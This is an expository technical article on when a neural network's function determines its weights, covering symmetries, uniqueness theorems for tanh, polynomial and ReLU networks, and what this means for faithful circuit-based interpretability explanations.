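# Identifiability of neural network weights and what it implies for faithful explanation

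## What it means for a function to determine a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training sets their values, after which the network returns one definite output for every input. The parameters are identifiable if someone who knew only those outputs could work out the parameters' values. Statisticians ask whether this is possible for any model with parameters, and when it isn't, no amount of data will settle the values. Neural network parameters are at least partly unidentifiable. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, start from the observation that different parameter values can produce the same function.

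Whether a network's function determines its constants matters for both security and interpretability. A company that sells access to a model may not want customers to reconstruct it, and an attacker who knows the constants can more easily fool the model or extract its training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a trained network by taking its internal computation apart. If many settings of the constants produce the same behaviour, an explanation based on one setting may describe something peculiar to that setting. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give both reasons for their work, and hold that an interpretation of a network's layers means more when the constants are unique up to a few elementary operations.

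### From weights to functions

The plainest architecture is the feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, to every entry. The last layer usually leaves out the non-linear step. A common activation function is ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With one hidden layer the network computes

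f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and the entries of the hidden layer are its neurons. The word "weights" will cover all the adjustable numbers, biases included.

The realisation map sends each setting θ of the weights to the function f_θ that the network computes. The fibre of a function is the set of all settings, within one architecture, that produce that function. If every fibre contained only one setting, the function would determine the weights exactly.

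A network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output shows why this rarely happens. Suppose it computes 2·ReLU(3x − 1), which is zero up to x = 1/3 and then rises with slope 6. Doubling the incoming weight and the bias while halving the outgoing weight gives 1·ReLU(6x − 2), which is the same function because ReLU(2t) = 2·ReLU(t). Any positive factor λ works in place of 2, so the fibre is a curve of settings with incoming weight 3λ, bias −λ, outgoing weight 2/λ and an output bias of zero.

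The size of each weight is thus a convention, but the product of the incoming and outgoing weights is 6 everywhere on the curve, and the product of the bias and the outgoing weight is −2. A property that is the same for every member of a fibre is an invariant. On the function's graph, the first product is the slope after the bend, and the two products together place the bend at 1/3.

Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, extended the idea to ReLU networks of any depth. They multiply the weights along each path from an input or a bias to the output. If every hidden neuron has a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero outgoing weight, two settings differ only by rescaling exactly when all these products and the signs of the weights agree. The signs are necessary because the network −2·ReLU(−3x + 1) also has the products 6 and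 −2, yet it rises with slope 6 until x = 1/3 and stays at zero afterwards.

Adding a second neuron gives 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x + 2). Swapping the two neurons changes the weight vector but not the function, because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and each neuron also has its own rescaling factor.

Reordering and rescaling are symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the computed function unchanged. An architecture's symmetries depend on its components, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them. Reordering the neurons in a layer is a symmetry whenever they share an activation function. Positive rescaling is a symmetry for ReLU and related activation functions. With tanh, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can change sign together because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).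 Two layers with no activation function between them have many more symmetries, because any invertible matrix applied in one layer cancels against its inverse in the next. These standard symmetries are common to every network of an architecture. Some networks also have hidden symmetries, where two weight settings compute the same function although no standard symmetry relates them.

Rescaling also means that small changes to the weights can change the function in fewer independent ways than there are weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) defines the functional dimension of an architecture as the highest rank, over all weight settings and all finite sets of inputs, of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Informally, it counts the independent ways in which small changes to the weights change the function. The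 two-neuron network has seven weights, including the output bias, but its functional dimension is five, because small changes to the weights can alter only the positions of the two bends, the two changes of slope and the vertical offset. The two rescaling factors account for the difference. Reordering does not lower the functional dimension, because it moves the weights from one setting to a separate one instead of changing them gradually.

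### Degrees of identifiability

Grillo and Montúfar call a setting of the weights identifiable if its function determines it up to the standard symmetries. The two-neuron network's weights are identifiable in this sense. The network's graph bends at −2 and at 1/3, so each neuron must produce one bend. The graph is also flat to the left of both bends. A neuron that was active on that side would contribute a downward slope there, and the other neuron could not cancel it, because both bends turn upward. Both neurons must therefore be active only to the right of their bends, which leaves only their order and scale free.

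Theorems in this field come in several strengths, and the words that distinguish them are easy to skim over.

| Kind of identifiability | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Unique weights | The function gives back the very numbers. |
| Unique up to symmetry | The function gives back the numbers once someone has chosen an order and a scale for the neurons. |
| Generic | The promise holds for all settings outside an exceptional set of measure zero. |
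| Local | No other setting close by computes the same function, rescaling aside. |
| Finite-sample | The outputs at finitely many suitable inputs are enough. |

In some networks, the function determines the weights uniquely. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) proves this for generic weights in residual networks, where each layer adds its input to its output, when the activation function is a polynomial of degree at least five with generic coefficients. Adding the input ties each neuron to a fixed coordinate, so reordering the neurons no longer leaves the function unchanged.

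In that theorem, "generic" excludes settings that satisfy certain polynomial equations. A random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one, but training is not such a draw and may steer a network onto the exceptional set or close to it. Grillo and Montúfar prove something weaker than genericity, that nearly every ReLU architecture has an open set of identifiable settings. This set has positive volume, but the result does not establish how much of the parameter space it fills. Zhao and colleagues call a whole architecture identifiable only if the symmetries connect all members of every fibre. A single degenerate network can therefore make the architecture non-identifiable, even if all the network's neighbours are identifiable.

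Local identifiability does not rule out distant weight settings that compute the same function. Stock and Gribonval give an example in which two settings of a two-neuron network compute the same function of one variable. Up to rescaling, each is the only setting in its own neighbourhood that computes the function, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Local identifiability is still useful because training changes the weights in small steps.

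It also matters which inputs two functions agree on. Someone who observes 2·ReLU(3x − 1) only for x ≥ 1 sees the straight line 6x − 2. The network 2·ReLU(3x) − 2 produces the same line there, although its bend is at 0. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use a similar example to motivate one of the conditions in their theorem. For the first layer, this condition requires every neuron to switch on or off somewhere inside the observed region. The region must also have an interior, so a finite list of test inputs does not meet their conditions. Stock and Gribonval do prove a result for finite lists, but their conclusion is only local. For one hidden layer in which every neuron is connected and no two neurons switch at the same place, at most (inputs + 1) × (hidden neurons + 1) well-chosen points are enough, which is six for the two-neuron network. However, the right points depend on the weights,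 which the observer does not yet know.

Every row of the table assumes that outputs are exactly equal. Near-equality is a harder case. Inverse stability means that nearly equal functions have nearly equal weights, after accounting for the symmetries. It fails in general when the distance between functions is measured by their largest difference in output. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a construction in which the networks' outputs shrink uniformly to zero, while any weights that compute them must grow without bound.

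### The invariance criterion

What can an observer of the function learn about the weights, if not their values? Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, states the rule for one family of networks, and the reasoning carries over to any other. A property P of the weights can be inferred from the function only if it is constant on each fibre:

if f_θ = f_η, then P(θ) = P(η).

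If two settings of the weights compute the same function but differ in a property P, they give identical outputs on every input, so no test of behaviour, however long, can tell them apart.

In the two-neuron network, the statement "the first neuron's incoming weight is below 5" fails the criterion because rescaling changes the weight and reordering changes which neuron comes first. The statement "some neuron switches on at x = 1/3" passes. Many statements about a network's representation, the pattern of activations in a hidden layer for given inputs, also fail. For example, at x = 1 the two hidden activations are 2 and 3, so the second neuron looks more active. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight changes the activations to 4 and 3 without changing any output.

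The criterion is weaker than requiring identifiable weights, because an invariant can be recoverable even when the weights are not. Meeting it is only a first step, and Konda treats the sensitivity of finite observations as a separate problem to address once the function is known to determine the property.

### Explaining a network whose weights are known

So far the observer has had only the function. A researcher explaining a trained network usually has the weights as well, and is instead uncertain whether those weights determine an explanation. This is a separate question from whether the network's behaviour determines its weights, and answering either one does not answer the other. Researchers disagree about how closely the two are connected, and in particular about whether a faithful explanation requires identifiable weights.

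Much of the work on the second question concerns circuits, which are subsets of a network's components said to produce a given behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat the network as a graph of components and connections, and call a sparse part of it a circuit if it recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They say this definition deliberately depends on the method, since the result varies with how one draws the graph, selects the connections and scores the outcome.

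To find and test circuits, researchers intervene on the network while it runs. Ablation overwrites an internal activation with a neutral value, such as zero or an average over many inputs. Patching overwrites it with the same component's value on another input. In the usual procedure, as Makou and colleagues describe it, researchers first run the network on the original prompt, then on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal. In a third run, they swap one component's activation between the two and let the rest of the computation proceed.

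The choice of replacement value can matter a lot. In the two-neuron network, the output at x = 1 is 16, of which the first neuron contributes 4. Setting that neuron to zero gives 12, setting it to its average over the inputs 1 and 2 gives 19, and patching in its value from x = 2 gives 22. An intervention that seems to remove the neuron can thus lower or raise the output. Rescaling the neuron changes none of these results, because the outgoing weight compensates. Because the result depends on the replacement value, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only together with a stated patching setting, which specifies what is overwritten and where the new values come from.

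The same dependence enters the scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures a circuit C by

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

with each term averaged over a dataset. Here m is some measure of the output, M is the intact model, m(C) is the value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) is the value when everything is. A perfect circuit scores 1. Let the second neuron alone be the circuit, and take the output at x = 1 as the measure. With zeros as replacement values the score is 12/16, or 0.75. With averages over the inputs 1 and 2 it is (19 − 21)/(16 − 21), or 0.4. The network and the proposed circuit are the same in both calculations.

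### Three demands on an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the network computes, including under intervention. If it implies that overwriting some activation will change the output in a certain way, the output should change in that way. In research on language systems, where the term has a longer history, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong account of the model's reasons. They found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness and argued for treating it as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes assessing faithfulness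 as an open problem, with different proxies resting on different assumptions.

Jacovi and Goldberg found an assumption in the literature that bears directly on identifiability, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg do not judge whether the assumption is correct. Adopting it would mean deciding in advance that behaviour determines the computation behind it, so the definition above refers to the computation itself.

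An explanation is stable if it does not change under function-preserving changes to the weights or under defensible changes in the analysis. "The network relies most on the neuron with the largest incoming weight" fails the first condition. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron has the largest incoming weight, 3 against 1, but rescaling the second neuron by a factor of ten raises its incoming weight to 10 without changing the function. On the second condition, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent people who study the same system with the same tool, but with different reasonable settings, would arrive at the same statement. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, label single neurons with concepts and use "stability" to mean getting the same label from different sets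 of test data.

An explanation is decisive if the evidence for it rules out incompatible rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formalizes this requirement by defining an interpretability task as a set of questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, up to symmetries accepted beforehand. We use "decisive" for explanations to avoid confusion with identifiable weights. All three terms are working definitions, and other authors define them differently.

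Even when all of a small network's weights are known, more than one circuit can account for its behaviour. Let the output be 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) and set both inputs to 1, which gives an output of 1. Setting either inner neuron, ReLU(x₁) or ReLU(x₂), to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero reduces it to 0. A circuit through either neuron alone reproduces the behaviour, so testing whether a circuit is sufficient does not distinguish between the two. *Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination and recommends a richer set of interventions as the main remedy. Here, silencing the neurons separately and then together shows that either one is enough, which neither circuit shows on its own.

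## Uniqueness theorems for smooth and polynomial networks

A tanh network's function is unchanged by two standard symmetries, reordering the neurons in a layer and flipping the signs of all the weights attached to one neuron. In 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether any other change to the weights preserves the function, and *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) credits him with posing the uniqueness problem. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that no other change does for tanh networks with one hidden layer, provided that no neuron is redundant, and later work extended the result to any depth.

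### Sussmann's theorem

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states the theorem for networks with one input and one output,

f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h·tanh(b_h·x + c_h).

Hidden neuron i has incoming weight bᵢ, bias cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, and d is the output bias. A setting of these weights is reducible if it meets any of four conditions:

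- Some aᵢ is zero, so the neuron has no effect on the output.
- Some bᵢ is zero, so the neuron is constant and d can absorb it.
- Two neurons have the same incoming weight and the same bias, so a single neuron can replace them.
- Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases. A sign flip makes the two equal, so a single neuron can again replace them.

In each case, a network with one fewer neuron computes the same function. Sussmann proved the converse, that an irreducible network is the smallest that computes its function. He also proved that two irreducible settings compute the same function exactly when one can be turned into the other by reordering hidden neurons and flipping signs. The fibre of an irreducible network with ten hidden neurons therefore has 10!·2¹⁰ = 3,715,891,200 members, each isolated from the rest.

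The proof starts by flipping signs until every incoming weight in both networks is positive. The difference between the networks is then a sum of tanh terms and a constant, and this sum is zero for every x. The tanh terms within each network all differ, so a term can occur at most twice in the sum, once from each network. Different tanh terms with positive incoming weights, together with the constant function, are linearly independent, so every coefficient must be zero once matching terms are combined. If a neuron had no counterpart in the other network, its non-zero outgoing weight would be one of these coefficients, so every neuron has a counterpart. The outgoing weights of each pair cancel in the subtraction, so they are equal.

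Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, show that the terms are independent by letting x take complex values. The poles of tanh(bx + c), the points where it becomes infinite, form a column in the complex plane with real part −c/b. The lowest pole above the real axis is at height π/(2b). If several neurons share a column, their values of b differ, so the neuron with the largest b has a pole closer to the real axis than any of the others' poles. No other term in the sum can cancel that pole, so the sum can't be constant.

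Sussmann's theorem bears on whether single neurons are a sensible unit of explanation. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online notebook entry, compares hidden layers with the factors of factor analysis, which the data determine only up to a rotation. If hidden layers had the same freedom, an equivalent network could spread one neuron's response to a person's face over many neurons, so the original neuron would have no special standing. The theorem rules this out for irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer because their function determines the individual neurons up to order and sign, although it doesn't follow that each neuron has a meaning of its own.

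Albertini and colleagues (1993) and Kůrková and Kainen (1994) extended the theorem to other activation functions. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved a counterpart for continuous-time recurrent networks, again under weak genericity assumptions.

### Networks with a redundant neuron

Suppose that a network with two hidden neurons computes 3·tanh(2x + 1), and that both neurons have incoming weight 2 and bias 1. Their outgoing weights could then be 1 and 2, 5 and −2, or any other pair that adds up to 3. The function fixes only the sum of the outgoing weights, which is invariant across these duplicated settings. The claim "the two neurons oppose each other" is true for 5 and −2 but false for 1 and 2, so no explanation of the function's behaviour can depend on it.

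The fibre contains more than this line of splits. When the outgoing weights are 3 and 0, the second neuron has no effect, so its incoming weight and bias can take any values. We can therefore also swap the neurons gradually without changing the function. We first bring the second neuron's incoming weight to 2 and its bias to 1, then gradually transfer the outgoing weight of 3 to it. The first neuron now has no effect, so its incoming weight and bias can be changed freely. In an irreducible network, the same swap is a jump between isolated points.

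Farrugia-Roberts proved this for every reducible tanh network with one hidden layer. A path of straight segments inside the fibre connects any two of its members. If half the neurons or fewer could compute the function, seven segments are enough, however wide the network is, because many of the moves can be made at once. Farrugia-Roberts also gives an algorithm that decides whether two parameter settings compute the same function. For each setting, it removes redundant neurons, makes the remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the neurons. The two settings compute the same function exactly when the results are identical.

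Reducible settings have measure zero, but training may still favour them because, as Farrugia-Roberts points out, they are simple solutions. By Sussmann's theorem, if five neurons can compute a function, then every ten-neuron setting that computes it is reducible. A network larger than its task requires can therefore reach an exact solution only at a reducible setting. How close trained networks come to such settings is an empirical question.

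### Deep tanh networks

Charles Fefferman extended uniqueness to networks with any number of layers. The full proof is in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994), and his paper with Markel sketches it. The proof again extends the network's output to complex inputs and recovers the weights from the locations of the output's singularities.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer has an evenly spaced column of poles. Their spacing gives the size of the incoming weight, and the column's position then gives the bias, up to sign. The neuron's output grows without bound near each pole, so the input to a second-layer neuron passes through infinitely many values at which that neuron has a pole. The resulting second-layer poles crowd around the first-layer pole. Third-layer poles crowd around second-layer poles in the same way, so the number of levels of crowding gives the depth of the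 network.

Fefferman recovers the next layer's weights from the poles that cluster around a single pole t₀. Replacing the input t by 1/(t − t₀) spreads these poles into nearly evenly spaced sequences, one for each neuron in the next layer. The spacing of each sequence gives the size of the weight connecting the neuron with the pole at t₀ to that next-layer neuron. Repeating this layer by layer gives the widths, weights and biases, up to reordering and sign flips.

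The argument fails if the sequences can't be told apart. The odd integers and the even integers together make up all the integers, so two neurons with such poles would look like one neuron with poles twice as close. Fefferman's theorem therefore assumes that consecutive layers are fully connected and that the weights are generic in a specific sense:

- All weights and biases are non-zero, and the biases within a layer differ in absolute value.
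- If two neurons in a layer of D neurons receive input from the same neuron, the ratio of their two incoming weights is not a fraction with a denominator of 100D² or less.

These conditions exclude only a set of measure zero, but computers store weights with finite precision. A single-precision number is a power of two multiplied by an integer below 2²⁴, or about 17 million. For any two such weights, the ratio in one order or the other has a denominator below 2²⁴. Once a layer has 410 neurons, 100D² exceeds that number, so every single-precision network with a layer that wide violates the second condition, however it was trained.

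### Symmetries that come from the activation function

Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these restrictions by starting from the activation function ρ. They define an affine symmetry as a relation

α₁·ρ(β₁t + γ₁) + … + αₙ·ρ(βₙt + γₙ) = ζ for all t,

where ζ is a constant and no smaller set of the terms satisfies such a relation. Every affine symmetry is a recipe for rewriting a network. For tanh, the only one besides the trivial ρ − ρ = 0 is tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, which produces the sign flips. The logistic function s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) satisfies s(t) + s(−t) = 1, so flipping a neuron also shifts a bias in the next layer. Clipped ReLU, which equals t between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that range, satisfies ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1). One neuron can therefore become two, and repeating the step gives infinitely many networks with the same function.

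Vlačić and Bölcskei proved that these recipes produce every network that computes a given function if and only if the only networks that compute the zero function are the empty network and networks that the recipes can shrink. Subtracting two networks that compute the same function gives a network that computes zero, so this generalises the first step of Sussmann's proof. They showed, again using poles, that tanh meets the condition, as does a wider class of similar functions that includes the logistic function.

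For tanh, the resulting theorem covers feedforward networks of any shape, including those with missing connections or connections that skip layers. It requires that every neuron has a path to the output and that no two neurons with the same inputs have identical or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases. Any two such networks that compute the same function differ only by reordering of neurons and sign flips. The theorem settled a question Fefferman had left open, and it also applies to single-precision weights.

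The condition fails for ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions. Smoothness is not enough to guarantee it either, as GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, shows. GELU(t) is t·Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because Φ(t) + Φ(−t) = 1,

GELU(t) − GELU(−t) = t = ½·GELU(2t) − ½·GELU(−2t).

Both sides are networks with two hidden neurons. Neither can lose a neuron without changing its function, and reordering the neurons doesn't turn one network into the other, so this is a hidden symmetry. Random weights would not contain an exact mirror-image pair, so the case is exceptional, but Sussmann's theorem still doesn't carry over to GELU with the same short list of exceptions.

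### Polynomial activations

Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and networks with polynomial activations can be studied with algebraic geometry. The simplest such activation is a power, ρ(t) = tʳ. The standard symmetries of a network with this activation are reordering hidden neurons and rescaling their weights. Rescaling is a symmetry because (λt)ʳ = λʳtʳ.

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, distinguish global from finite identifiability. An architecture is globally identifiable if generic weights are unique up to the standard symmetries, and finitely identifiable if generic weights have only finitely many alternatives beyond those symmetries. Their main theorem is that a deep polynomial network without biases is finitely identifiable if every pair of consecutive layers is finitely identifiable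 as a separate two-layer network, with its number of inputs reduced to the width of the narrowest layer so far. These two-layer networks correspond to decompositions of tensors (arrays with several indices) into simple terms, and classical theorems give conditions under which such decompositions are unique.

Usevich and colleagues conjectured that the same assumptions give global identifiability. Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, proved this for networks with at least two outputs when the degree of each activation is at least twice its layer's width minus one. The rest of the conjecture is open.

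Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns only generic weights. Usevich and colleagues give a network with squares as activations that computes the two outputs

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

In the first hidden layer, one setting of the weights computes x₁² and x₂², while another computes (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², which later layers recombine into the same outputs. No neuron is redundant in either setting, and each pair of consecutive layers is unique when taken alone. Yet the first hidden layer keeps the two inputs separate in one setting and mixes them in the other, and someone who observes only the function cannot tell which the network does.

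A high enough degree rules out such cases. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) includes a uniqueness theorem for every setting without a removable neuron, if the degree exceeds 4D(D − 1), where D is the largest width. For layers of two neurons, as in the example, the theorem requires a degree of at least nine.

A general polynomial activation has several terms that scale differently, so rescaling neurons is no longer a symmetry and only reordering them remains. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) turns the identifiability of these networks into a problem in algebra. Kohn and colleagues conjectured that if p₁, …, p_k are different non-constant polynomials, then σ(p₁), …, σ(p_k) are linearly independent whenever the activation σ is generic and its degree exceeds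 some bound that depends only on k.

Sussmann's subtraction works one layer at a time if neurons that receive different inputs have linearly independent outputs. When two networks have equal outputs, subtracting one from the other gives a linear relation between their last hidden layers. By independence, every neuron in one of these layers must receive the same input as some neuron in the other. The two layers therefore match up to order, and the same argument then applies to the previous layer.

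In August 2026 Kohn and colleagues proved the conjecture for two polynomials, and for any number of polynomials if the bound may grow with the degrees of the pᵢ. This settled identifiability for networks with one hidden layer and for deep networks whose activation degrees rise steeply from layer to layer. In October, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (Chang and Hendi, 2026) removed the bound's dependence on these degrees. The exceptional set of activations may still depend on them, but the result is enough for identifiability at any fixed depth. For networks without biases and with a generic activation that is zero at zero, the weights are now provably unique up to the order of the neurons exactly when no neuron is removable.

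The stronger conjecture, with one exceptional set for inputs of every degree, remains open. The extension to biases is also open, and to prove it Kohn and colleagues would also need the constant function to be independent of the others.

The required degrees vary widely. The degrees below suffice when every layer has between 2 and 10 neurons. The first and last rows hold with or without biases, and the other rows apply to networks without them.

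| Activation and network | Sufficient degree | What the function determines | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, widths never increase, two or more outputs | 2 | Generic weights, up to finitely many alternatives | Usevich and colleagues |
| Power, widths in any order | 19 | Generic weights, up to finitely many alternatives | Usevich and colleagues |
| Power, two or more outputs | 19 | Generic weights | Massarenti and Mella |
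| Power | 361 | All weights without a removable neuron | *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* |
| Generic polynomial | 914 | All weights without a removable neuron | Chang and Hendi |
| Generic polynomial, residual network of constant width | 5 | Generic weights, including the neurons' order | Dahlgren and colleagues |

A degree of 914 is far too high to be practical, though Chang and Hendi do not claim that their bound is the best possible. For residual networks, by contrast, Dahlgren and colleagues require a degree of five regardless of width or depth.

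### From the theorems to a real network

All these theorems assume that two functions agree exactly on the whole input space. For tanh and polynomial networks this demands less than it seems to, since two such functions that agree on any small open region agree everywhere. Agreement at finitely many points is another matter, and Vlačić and Bölcskei warn that it can only enlarge the set of matching networks. Rounding is a further obstacle. Consider

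tanh(2x + 1) + 2·tanh(2.001x + 1) and 5·tanh(2x + 1) − 2·tanh(2.001x + 1).

Both networks are irreducible, so each function determines its weights except for the neurons' order and signs, which allow eight combinations. But the two functions differ by at most 0.0025 at every x, while their outgoing weights differ by 4. An observer who measures outputs to two decimal places can't reliably distinguish neurons that reinforce each other from neurons that counteract each other. A nearly redundant neuron is therefore enough to make a network unidentifiable in practice.

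The observer must also know what kind of network produced the function. The tanh theorems show that the function determines the number and arrangement of the neurons, but only if the neurons are assumed to be tanh neurons. The polynomial theorems compare parameter settings within one fixed architecture. Usevich and colleagues leave open whether a network with layer widths 2, 4, 4 and 2 can be reduced to two different identifiable networks, with widths 2, 3, 4, 2 and 2, 4, 3, 2. If it can, each would be unique within its own architecture, and the observer could not choose between them from the function alone.

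## Uniqueness theorems for ReLU networks and where they fail

The behaviour of a tanh or polynomial network on one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. This is not true of ReLU networks, because their functions are piecewise linear and the formula on one piece does not determine the formula on the next. The information about individual neurons lies at the boundaries between pieces, so the uniqueness theorems for ReLU networks concern the geometry of those boundaries.

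### Folds and bends

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden layers,

a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂), g = ReLU(a + b − 1).

The graph of a has a fold along the line x₁ = 0, where the neuron switches on, and the graph of b has one along x₂ = 0. Every neuron in the first hidden layer folds the function along a straight line or, with more than two inputs, a hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space).

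The neuron g switches on where a + b = 1. If both inputs are positive, this is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. If x₂ is negative, b is zero and the condition becomes x₁ = 1, and if x₁ is negative, it becomes x₂ = 1. The fold of g therefore has three straight pieces and bends at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it crosses the folds of the first layer. Mathematicians call such a surface a bent hyperplane.

Where two folds cross, the fold from the earlier layer continues straight and the one from the later layer bends, so the bend shows which neuron comes first. But part of a crossing may be invisible. The output is constant wherever g is off, so the folds of a and b don't show there. Only the part of the line x₂ = 0 to the right of x₁ = 1 is visible in the output, and three visible pieces meet at (1, 0) instead of four. Grillo and Montúfar show how to tell which layer each piece belongs to. The two pieces that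 border the region of constant output belong to the later layer, and the third belongs to the earlier one.

This sorting rule holds for generic weights, but for exceptional weights even the order of the layers can be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give a function with three folds that meet at one point, and three weight settings that compute it. Each setting puts a different fold in the first layer.

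The angle of a bend also depends on the strength of a connection. If g = ReLU(a + w·b − 1) for some positive w, the middle piece of its fold lies on x₁ + w·x₂ = 1, while the piece below x₂ = 0 stays on x₁ = 1. A larger w makes the bend at (1, 0) sharper, and with w = 0 there is no bend. The angle therefore determines w once the scale of the neurons is fixed. In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this observation to develop an algorithm that recovers a network's weights from its folds. The algorithm works only if the folds of every two neurons in adjacent layers cross and the crossings are visible in the output.

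The position of a fold does not show on which side the neuron is active. ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) have the same fold and differ only by a linear function, since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give an example in which this matters:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The three expressions in brackets add up to zero, so reversing all their signs leaves f unchanged. At the input (1, 0), only the second neuron is active in the original network and only the third in the reversed one. This cancellation requires an exact relation between the weights, which generic weights do not satisfy.

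### Four theorems and their conditions

In 2020, Phuong and Lampert's *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* gave the first uniqueness theorem for deep ReLU networks. It proved that, for architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output, reordering and rescaling are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function of every network with that architecture. The proof constructs one network for each such architecture whose weights are unique up to order and scale, which is enough to rule out any other change that works for every network. Other networks of the same architecture may still have hidden symmetries.

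In 2023 Bona-Pellissier and colleagues instead listed conditions that a given network can meet or fail. Each hidden layer's weight matrix must have linearly independent rows, so again no hidden layer can be wider than the one before it. Every neuron must switch between on and off somewhere inside the observed region, and the later layers must pass the resulting fold on to the output. The folds of later layers must not combine into a complete hyperplane inside the region, since an observer could mistake it for the fold of a first-layer neuron. The proof identifies the first layer from its straight folds, removes that layer and repeats the argument on the rest.

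If two networks meet these conditions and agree on the observed region, they have the same weights up to order and scale, so they also agree on all other inputs. Likewise, if a network that meets the conditions generated the data, a learned network that also meets them can reach zero expected error only if it has the same weights, up to order and scale. Because both networks must meet the conditions, the theorem does not rule out a network that violates them and fits equally well.

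Neither result covers networks that widen after the input. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) concluded in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of weights with positive measure has no hidden symmetries. Their construction adds one layer at a time. Each new neuron has positive incoming weights and a large negative bias, so it switches on only when the activations in the previous layer are large. Its fold then crosses every ray from zero through the non-negative activations, which makes it possible to force a crossing with every fold of the previous layer. The question remained open for networks that first widen and later become narrower than the input, such as one with layer widths 3, 5, 2, 4 and 1.

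Grillo and Montúfar found two gaps in this argument. First, the argument relies on Rolnick and Kording's theorem, which compares only networks whose folds all cross visibly, so another network without such crossings could still compute the same function. Second, the construction does not appear to keep every crossing visible. In an architecture with four layers of width two, they show a crossing at a point where every neuron in the third hidden layer is off, so the crossing is not visible in the output.

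Their own theorem, published in May 2026, closes both gaps for inputs of at least two dimensions and drops the conditions on relative width. If the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is a non-empty open set of weight settings that are unique up to reordering and rescaling. Any setting of the same architecture that computes the same function as a member of this set differs from that member only in those two ways.

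The proof again builds a network layer by layer. Each layer's folds run almost parallel through a chosen region, so they don't meet there, and the next layer's folds cross all of them. At least one neuron in each layer is active at every input in the starting region, so the crossings stay visible. The folds then determine the weights among all generic alternatives.

Exceptional alternatives need a separate argument. They satisfy polynomial equations, so the functions they compute form a set of lower dimension than the functions computed near the constructed network. After we remove the settings whose functions fall in this smaller set, the remaining settings still contain an open set whose members have no alternatives, exceptional or otherwise.

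| Theorem | Layer widths | Weights covered | Rivals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert | At least two before the output, never increasing | An open set | Generic ones |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Never increasing up to the last hidden layer | All settings that meet the listed conditions | Those that meet the same conditions |
| Grigsby and colleagues | Hidden layers at least as wide as the input | A set of positive measure | Those whose folds also cross visibly |
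| Grillo and Montúfar | At least two before the output | An open set | All |

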